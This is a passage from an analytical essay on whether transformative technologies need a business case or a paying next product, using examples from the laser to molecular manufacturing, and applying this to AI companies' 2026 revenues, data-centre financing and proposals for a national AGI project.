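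Molecular manufacturing had the broadest business case, since a machine that could assemble almost anything from molecules would have customers in every industry. But it had no intermediate products to sell. Products that companies sold as nanotechnology, such as coatings and smaller transistors, came from other methods and did not bring an assembler much closer. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such machines would perform. So the technology may have stalled because the physics is too hard, in which case buyers would not have helped.

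| Technology | Case for the whole, as people stated it beforehand | Paying next step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | None for telephone calls | Instruments for laboratories and the military | Arrived |
| Telephone | Vague | Business lines | Arrived |
| Photocopier | Far too small | Leased office machines | Arrived |
| Mobile phone | Too small by a factor of about 120 | Car phones | Arrived |
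| Web search | Advertising, on a modest scale | Advertisements and search for other sites | Arrived |
| Supersonic airliner | Options on more than 70 aircraft | None that covered the cost | Stalled |
| Picturephone | A million sets by 1980 | Too few buyers at the price | Stalled |
| Molecular manufacturing | Almost unlimited | None | Stalled |

The technologies that stalled had, if anything, more confident cases for the whole transformation, but they lacked buyers for the next product. Eight hand-picked examples can't establish a pattern, though, and the column about next steps relies on hindsight. In 1959, for example, Arthur D. Little would have entered "none" in that column for the photocopier.

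### Worth a great deal and still not built

A large expected benefit doesn't guarantee that anyone will pursue a technology either. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because it might harm others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that its researchers have investigated.

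The largest case is geoengineering, here meaning reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth to slow global warming. The researchers estimate that it would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century and cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year. In the second case, some countries have given up an estimated $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and thousands of lives, by not building nuclear power stations. The third case is challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month.

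Social norms and regulation blocked all three, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Climate scientists avoided geoengineering research until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Regulators also have an incentive to refuse, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for refusing something that would have gone well.

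AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt its own examples is that it is unclear who could have captured the value. A company cannot charge everyone who benefits from a cooler climate, so geoengineering may never have had a business case as defined here, however large the benefit. Nuclear power is a better example because electricity has identifiable buyers, but the reasons its costs rose are still disputed. AI Impacts also lists nanotechnology as a plausible case, but has not investigated it.

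### A worked example with invented numbers

The test of the inferential claim, which compares successes with failures, can cover next steps that make money as well as business cases for the whole transformation. As an example with invented figures, suppose people propose 100 transformations and 20 of them happen.

| | Arrived | Did not arrive | Share that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear case for the whole | 14 | 72 | 14 of 86, or 16% |
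| Clear case for the whole | 6 | 8 | 6 of 14, or 43% |
| No paying next step | 2 | 48 | 2 of 50, or 4% |
| Paying next step | 18 | 32 | 18 of 50, or 36% |

Before learning anything else about a proposal, we would give it a 20 per cent chance of success. Learning that it has no clear business case for the whole transformation lowers this only to about 16 per cent, because most of the successes had none either. Learning that it has no next step that people will pay for lowers it to 4 per cent. With these numbers, the sceptic should have asked what people will buy next instead of asking for a case for the whole, because the lack of a next product would have been a strong argument against the proposal.

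The two rows about the whole also show that a clear business case, though rare, more than doubles the chance of a transformation. A missing case can therefore be weak evidence against a proposal even though a good one is strong evidence for it.

The result depends most on how many successes lacked a clear business case, here 14 of 20. If only 4 had lacked one, learning that a case was missing would cut the chance of success to 4 in 76, or about 5 per cent, and the sceptic would be right. The number of failures that had a case matters much less. If AI Impacts is right that people often pass up profitable technologies, 16 of the 80 failures might have had a clear case instead of 8. The chance of success without a case would then be 14 in 78, or 18 per cent.

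The 4 per cent figure assumes that we can tell whether a paying next step exists. Suppose experts had missed that step for 6 of the 18 successes that had one, as the consultants did with the photocopier. They would then have reported no next step for 8 successes and 48 failures, so a proposal that experts say has no next step would have an 8 in 56 chance of success, or about 14 per cent. That is only slightly lower than the chance for a proposal with no business case for the whole transformation. An expert's opinion that nobody will buy the next product is therefore much weaker evidence than knowing that nobody will. A failed attempt to sell the product at a price that covers its cost is much better evidence, although Haloid might also have failed if it had tried to sell the 914 outright.

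### What real data would look like

To replace the invented figures, researchers would need a list of proposed transformations chosen without regard to how they turned out. They could take every proposal in certain magazines, company prospectuses and government reports from a given period. They would also need to decide in advance what counts as a transformation having happened, and by what date. People who did not know the outcomes would then read only documents from the time and record whether anyone had identified buyers for the complete technology, and whether anyone was selling, or could soon sell, an intermediate product.

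Elon University publishes predictions from the early years of the Internet with their authors and original wording. A 1994 book by Bill Eager, for example, predicted that American revenue from wireless data would approach $10 billion a year by 2000. Entries like this can show how people judged a technology's commercial prospects at the time. But people who publish predictions tend to be enthusiasts, and someone would still have to look for the proposals that nobody wrote a book about.

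Studies of new industries have better data on buyers, but only for the successes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Trajectories and the Birth of New Industries* describes Jeffrey Funk's research on 19 electronics industries, from digital watches to mobile phones, which drew on interviews and almost 100 published sources. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* covers products sold in the United States over 150 years, and argues that sales start low because the first versions are primitive. Both could help estimate how many of the 20 successes had a next step that customers would pay for. Neither covers the 80 failures, because a product had to reach the market to be included, so the data has survivorship bias just as the anecdotes do.

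The sample would also be small, because most of the 24 technologies on Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list have no recorded forecasts. With 20 successes, moving a single technology from one row to another changes the answer noticeably. If 4 successes had lacked a paying next step instead of 2, the chance of success without one would double to almost 8 per cent. Researchers could enlarge the sample by including less important technologies, such as the photocopier, but then they would have to assume that transformative technologies behave like ordinary products.

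### Can someone always imagine a later case?

Nobody could have named the laser's eventual customers in advance, but this doesn't show that customers will also appear for another technology predicted to be transformative. The same argument could have been made for the Picturephone in 1970, and could still be made for passenger airships. If a missing business case never counts against a predicted transformation, no evidence could show that the prediction is wrong.

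The claim can be put in a form that the record could contradict. "A missing case for the whole is only weak evidence" is a statement about frequencies. It would be false if researchers went through the proposals and found that most of the successes had a clear case beforehand and most of the failures did not. The claim about next steps is even easier to contradict. It implies that a technology will stall if nobody will buy the next product and no sponsor will pay for it, so a technology that arrived anyway would count against it, provided that somebody had recorded the absence of buyers and sponsors beforehand.

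In the worked example, replying that buyers will turn up also does very little to support the proposal. The reply applies to all 100 proposals, so at most it cancels the small fall from 20 per cent to 16, and it gives no reason to think this proposal is more likely than the others. Altman's answer in 2019 had the same limitation. A generally intelligent machine might well find a way to make money, but investors could not learn from that whether OpenAI would ever build one, or who would pay in the meantime.

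To do better, a defender has to say what the next product is, who will buy it, at what price and by when. Haloid's plan included all of these, and a few months of leases were enough to test it. AT&T's plan for the Picturephone did too, but it failed the test. The deadline is the hardest part to set fairly. The first fibre-optic telephone cable crossed the Atlantic when the laser was 28 years old, so anyone who had set a 20-year deadline for the laser to be useful in ocean telephony would have counted it as a failure.

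## Artificial intelligence as it is being built

Haloid and AT&T were forecasting sales of their own products. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have also argued about who would build it, some of them more than a decade before there was much to sell.

### Rival predictions

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated this question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky thought a small team might find a few deep ideas and get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson asked how "lumpy" progress would be, meaning how much of it would come from large single advances. He thought most innovation consists of small improvements made by many firms that trade with one another, so a team with one good idea would still have to buy the rest from others. AI Impacts found that large jumps account for only a small part of past progress, which gives his view some support.

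In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took seriously the possibility that a single project could pull ahead in building AI far more capable than people. Whether one could depends on how its lead compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If a project is six months ahead and this transition takes one month, it will finish before its nearest rival has begun. If the transition takes ten years, a six-month lead matters little, because rivals have time to copy, hire and buy. Bostrom thought the transition could well be fast, because an AI system that can do AI research can help to improve itself.

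Eric Drexler, who had described the assembler that Joy feared, proposed an alternative in 2019. He expected very advanced abilities to come from many AI services working together, each with a limited task.

In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the American government would have some form of project to develop AGI by 2027 or 2028. He expected a frightening demonstration of AI's powers, or the discovery of Chinese spying, to persuade officials in Washington. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He cited the slow start of American uranium research as a precedent. Fermi waited months for his first funding, which was only $6,000, and the government launched a full-scale effort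 only at the end of 1941.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI would change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguished between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting organisations to change how they work. They expected the last step to limit how fast the economy changed, much as Max More had told Kurzweil.

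Later that year, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed Drexler's idea in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They suggest that general ability may first appear in a "patchwork" of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In their example, one agent takes on the job of producing a financial report and hands out the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse them. Together, the agents can do something that none of them can do alone.

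The argument that general intelligence could come from many linked agents is about cost. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and suppliers specialise to meet that demand. The easier the agents are for businesses to use, the faster they link up. There might never be a clear moment when general intelligence arrived, since no single system would have it.

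### Selling the next model

Altman said in 2019 that OpenAI had no idea how it would earn revenue. The company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Its rival Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, took in about $17 billion. Anthropic's figures come from documents it published to sell shares to the public, which The Tech Portal summarises in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

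| Billions of dollars | Revenue, April–June 2026 | Operating profit or loss | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11.5 | +1.0 | 17.0 | −0.6 |
| OpenAI | 6.7 | −10.1 | 10.0 | −10.9 |

According to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*, the companies calculate revenue differently, so the rows are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's results are also "adjusted", which usually means a company has left out some costs, such as pay in shares. OpenAI told investors that by the end of September its sales were running at about $50 billion a year, although another report had put the figure at $70 billion.

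Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of this was an accounting loss on notes it had issued to raise money, which lenders can exchange for shares. When the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and it recorded the increase as a loss.

Roughly two-thirds of the money Anthropic had spent by the end of June came from sales. It had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. It had therefore used a little over $9 billion of investors' money, while customers had paid it about $21 billion since the start of 2025. OpenAI is in a much weaker position and loses $1.09 for every dollar it takes in.

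That loss doesn't show whether OpenAI charges its customers less than it costs to serve them. The same computers can serve customers or train the next model, and the operating loss includes both costs. A company that makes money on every customer can still report a heavy loss if it spends more than that profit on research. But if OpenAI loses money on every customer, it doesn't yet have a next step that pays for itself, however many people use the product.

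AI sales resemble the pattern Kurzweil described for speech recognition, in which each better version sold well and older ones quickly lost value. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' use and spending, so it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. OpenAI has cut prices to win customers. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 companies each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September.

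Anthropic's investors were buying into a stated transformation, unlike Edison's motor customers or Nvidia's gamers. The company argued in its draft prospectus that AI would change the world economy far more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity or the internet. It valued the opportunity at about $40 trillion, its estimate of what the world's "knowledge workers" produced in 2025. Sterling's complaint that the Singularity had no business model no longer quite holds, since Anthropic has now published something like one.

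However, the $40 trillion is a poor business case by the definition used here. It is the value of work that people now do, and is little guide to how much of that work AI could do, what buyers would pay for it, or what it would cost to supply. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about 0.17 per cent of the $40 trillion. The theoretical market for molecular manufacturing was even larger.

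### Who pays for the data centres

Anthropic has been able to grow without spending much of its investors' money, partly because other companies bought the buildings and chips. It rents much of its computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. By November 2026 it had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year.

Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle do most of the building. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) shows that their capital spending is on course to exceed the cash their businesses generate for the first time. The following figures come from *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (The Irish Times, 2026), which summarises the same research.

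| Five companies together, billions of dollars | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 97 | 416 | 801 |
| Cash from operations | 252 | 603 | 708 |
| Spending as a share of cash | 38% | 69% | 113% |

Until 2025 the companies could pay for data centres with income from advertising, online shopping and software. People who clicked on search advertisements were therefore helping to fund AI, much as gamers had helped to fund circuits in graphics chips that few of them used. The shortfall in 2026 means borrowing from lenders, who expect repayment on fixed dates. Oracle plans to spend more than twice its cash flow, while Alphabet and Microsoft will still spend slightly less than their cash flow.

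Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the United States will invest $10.3 trillion in AI data centres and their power supply from 2025 to 2032, or 3.63 per cent of national output a year. That would be a larger share than the country's canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms took. Most of this building has not happened yet, and measures of recent spending are much lower, as the table shows.

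| Investment | Period | Share of US output a year |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1870–1890 | 2.2% |
| Highways | 1956–1973 | 1.1% |
| AI, September projection | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |
| AI, revised in October | 2025–2032 | 3.2% |
| AI, Goldman Sachs estimate | 2026 | 1.9% |
| AI, Epoch AI estimate | Early 2026 | About 0.8% |

The Goldman Sachs figure comes from Mint's *The AI build-out is becoming the biggest economic bet in US history*, and the October revision from The Indian Express' *AI's trillion-dollar bet*. Epoch AI, a research group, gets a lower figure because it counts only data-centre construction, networking equipment and the part of computer spending above its earlier trend. If spending averaged no more than 1.9 per cent in 2025 and 2026, it would have to average roughly 4 per cent for the next six years to reach the September projection. By the Goldman Sachs measure, present spending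 on AI has passed spending on the highways but not on the railways.

### What the government has done

The government has so far contributed little of this money. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation, but Congress has not created one.

A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, comparing its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. It is meant to speed up scientific research by giving scientists better AI tools and access to government data. The Department of Energy runs it as about 300 separate projects. It looks more like the wartime research contracts that Gross and Sampat studied, which covered many fields, than like the effort to build the bomb. It also pays people to use AI in their own work, so even its largest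 successes would not be a government-built AGI.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, one against mass surveillance of Americans and one against weapons that attack without human control. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label usually meant for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic went to court.

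A chipmaker of the early 1960s could hardly have refused the government, which bought nearly all the chips. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, well under 1 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The supply-chain label was a larger threat, because defence contractors might have stopped using Anthropic's models too. The dispute shows that the state can put heavy pressure on an AI company without directing its research.

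### How large could a national project be?

According to *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a project like the one the commission proposed would be started by the US government, pool private companies' computing power, and take about as large a share of national output as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks. Berg and Ho put those peaks at 0.4 and 0.8 per cent, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year today. Their Apollo figure is twice Levin and Maas's because it covers NASA's whole budget.

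If the project spent $244 billion a year for three years, with a fifth going on things other than hardware, it could train a model with about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. This assumes that chips give 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year, and that the project runs all of its chips for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed. Berg and Ho also extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave about 3 × 10²⁹. They settled on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend and about 10,000 times the computing that OpenAI used for its 2023 model GPT-4.

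The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it. They acknowledged that a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could interrupt deliveries. They also acknowledged that very large training runs need smaller trial runs first, which take time whatever the budget.

Their funding estimate of $244 billion now looks modest. The five companies plan more than three times that much capital spending for 2026, though some of it pays for ordinary cloud computing and other business. By either estimate, private AI investment as a share of output has already reached or passed the Apollo peak. A government that wanted a faster project would therefore gain more from combining what companies own than from adding money. Berg and Ho calculated that pooling these resources alone would give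 the largest project four or five times as much computing power, or about one year of progress by their estimate.

### For and against a single project

Aschenbrenner's main reason for a government project was security. A trained model is a file, and a spy who copies it gets the result of billions of dollars of work. Aschenbrenner doubted that any private company could keep out a determined foreign state without help from American intelligence agencies. He also thought that no chief executive should control something that could be a decisive weapon, and that democratic governments already have working institutions for controlling weapons. He expected a government project to be clumsy and admitted he had no confidence that it would handle safety well, but he thought competing companies would do worse.

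His safety argument depends on the lead. A company that is three months ahead and has doubts about its newest system can pause for three months, but its rivals will catch up, and some may not pause. A single national project could use some of its lead to pause. That only works if foreign rivals are far enough behind, and an announced American project would give them a reason to hurry. Levin and Maas argue that a state must assume its rivals can also sprint. A project meant to create time for caution could therefore reduce that time.

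Narayanan and Kapoor oppose concentrating the technology in a few hands because a single mistake or theft would do more damage, and because competition has helped expose weaknesses. They would rather make society better at withstanding misuse. Watching one guarded laboratory would also be the wrong safeguard if, as the patchwork theory suggests, general ability can emerge from many ordinary agents that trade with one another. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose rules for markets of agents, such as separating them from the open internet and real financial systems.

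The older projects can help show whether the state could build AGI quickly, but not who ought to control it. AI already meets the condition for speed that the Fifth Generation lacked, because its central method works and has improved as developers spent more. Success would be harder to check than it was for the bomb, which either exploded or didn't, because people disagree about what would count as AGI. Paying customers provide a rough check, since they notice when a model fails at their work, but a secret project would lose most of them.

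Aschenbrenner also expected civilian uses to flourish after the emergency, as he thought nuclear power had. Nuclear power is a poor example because American utilities cancelled reactors. His other example, Boeing's passenger jets, is better evidence because airlines wanted them at a price that covered the jets' cost.

### How the predictions look in December 2026

Aschenbrenner's deadline for a government project has not passed, so the lack of one does not yet prove him wrong. His revenue forecast was about right. He expected AI to bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI alone took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $108 billion a year. But the leading companies are moving away from a merger. They compete on price for the same business customers, and Anthropic has just sold shares to the public.

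No project has taken a lasting lead. OpenAI fell behind Anthropic in 2026 by some measures, then recovered with new models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger thezvi judges that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter and retook the lead with its next model. Hanson would expect such short leads, but they are weak evidence against Bostrom, whose argument concerns what happens once AI can do most of the research. The blogger also concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to reach that point, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

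Drexler's picture describes how companies use AI better than how developers build it. Companies use AI for separate tasks such as writing software and building financial models, and demand for cheap models is strong enough for OpenAI to keep cutting their prices. But the same few general models do most of these jobs. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not finish software tasks that took people more than three hours. The best models can now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which weakens the argument that general ability has to come from combining narrow systems. This progress doesn't weaken their argument about cost, because a cheap model is still the better buy for an easy task.

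Narayanan and Kapoor can cite productivity as evidence for their view. The bank JP Morgan wrote in August 2026 that broad gains in the United States "remain elusive". But customers have bought AI much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor might have expected. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was more than 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Factories bought electric motors for decades before their productivity rose, so fast sales and slow gains can occur together. Two years of heavy spending on AI is too short a period to tell whether the gains are delayed or will fall short of expectations.

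### AI's place in the grid

OpenAI and Anthropic belong with Count Zeppelin in the grid of who pays and what they are aiming at, because he also sold a product while working toward a transformation. Unlike him, they have rivals with much the same aim and found customers within a few years. Each company is a deliberate project with its own budget and stated goal, but nobody directs the industry. The thousands of firms that build products on the two companies' models mostly belong with the makers of factory motors.

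Samuel Insull's electricity business is a closer parallel in one respect. He planned the supply of power, much as a few AI companies and the owners of the data centres they rent now plan the supply of computing and models. Whether this supply transforms the economy depends largely on how customers reorganise their work, which suppliers can influence only through price and quality.

Stated aims are weak evidence on their own, because a grand aim helps to sell shares. SpaceX, for example, claimed a $28.5 trillion market when it sold shares in June 2026. Anthropic's founders hold a share with 50.1 per cent of the ordinary votes, so public shareholders cannot force them to put profit first. This is somewhat better evidence, although founders like control for other reasons too.

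For now, a company that wants to transform the economy and one that only wants to keep its customers would usually both rush to release a better model. The two aims conflict when someone proposes slowing down. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models, but Anthropic will not do most of this unless the rest of the industry does. Kurzweil told Joy that nanotechnology had no single project to give up. In AI, a regulator could at least name the few companies involved, but each of them still has reason to fear that stopping alone would just lose its customers to the others.

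### What investors doubted in autumn 2026

In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers). They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances. On 5 November an index of large technology shares fell 6.4 per cent, and some investors then suggested a value of $1.1 trillion. Anthropic went ahead with its initial public offering on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in such an offering, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). The shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price.

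Part of the fall from $2 trillion to $1.1 trillion could reflect rising interest rates rather than a loss of faith in the technology. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today at 5 per cent interest and $51 at 7 per cent, so an investor whose view of AI had not changed would still have cut the price by about a sixth. Slowing growth also lowers share prices. Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 140 per cent in the second quarter and by 47 per cent in the third, which is still very fast but implies much lower sales a few years on than the earlier rate did.

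The more serious doubt is whether customers will pay enough in time. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the American AI industry would need annual revenue of about $3.55 trillion by 2032 to earn a 10 per cent return on the investment. That is about 33 times the current combined rate at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose sales would have to grow by about 80 per cent a year for six years to reach it alone. Other companies also sell AI, so the necessary growth is somewhat lower, but still far faster than most industries grow.

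The consultancy Bain similarly found that gains in existing markets would not justify the spending, so "entirely new markets must emerge", perhaps in robotics or new materials. Revenue from today's products may cover the cost of today's models but not of the data centres now under construction. This resembles the shortage of buyers that can interrupt an experience curve. Investors and lenders are covering the difference because they expect buyers to appear.

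When a company borrows to invest, its owners lose a larger share of their own money if the investment falls in value. If a company builds a data centre for $100 million with $80 million of debt, and the data centre then loses 10 per cent of its value, the owners lose half of their $20 million. Separate companies that build data centres and lease them out owe much of the debt, and private lenders publish little about these loans, so outsiders cannot easily tell who would bear the losses.

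A crash would not stop every developer at once. Anthropic could meet the $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year more than three times over, even with no sales, using the cash it held in September and the money it raised in November, which included $26 billion from Alphabet, Nvidia and other technology companies. OpenAI, which loses more than $10 billion a quarter, depends much more on new funding. The technology companies that invested in Anthropic are also among its suppliers, so a crash that hurt them could make both computing and new investment harder for Anthropic to get.

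Investor losses would also be weak evidence about whether AI transforms the economy. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* notes that electric utilities sold power at regulated rates and could not charge more to the manufacturers who gained most from it. Most of the benefit of electrification went to others. Many people who bought British railway shares in the 1840s lost money on lines that the country went on using. A low valuation for AI companies could mean that the technology will disappoint, or that it will succeed and competition will pass the gains on to customers.

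The comparison with railways is imperfect because the track left by investors who overbuilt in the 1840s lasted for decades. Computing equipment, which makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre, goes out of date much sooner. After a crash, the next owners would get useful buildings and power connections at a discount but would soon have to pay for new chips.

Sceptics might learn more from OpenAI's next price rise than from share prices. The company has been cutting prices while losing more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in, and low prices can attract customers who would leave if they had to pay the full cost. If OpenAI had to charge enough to cover both its service and its research, and businesses kept buying, that would be good evidence that the next step pays for itself.
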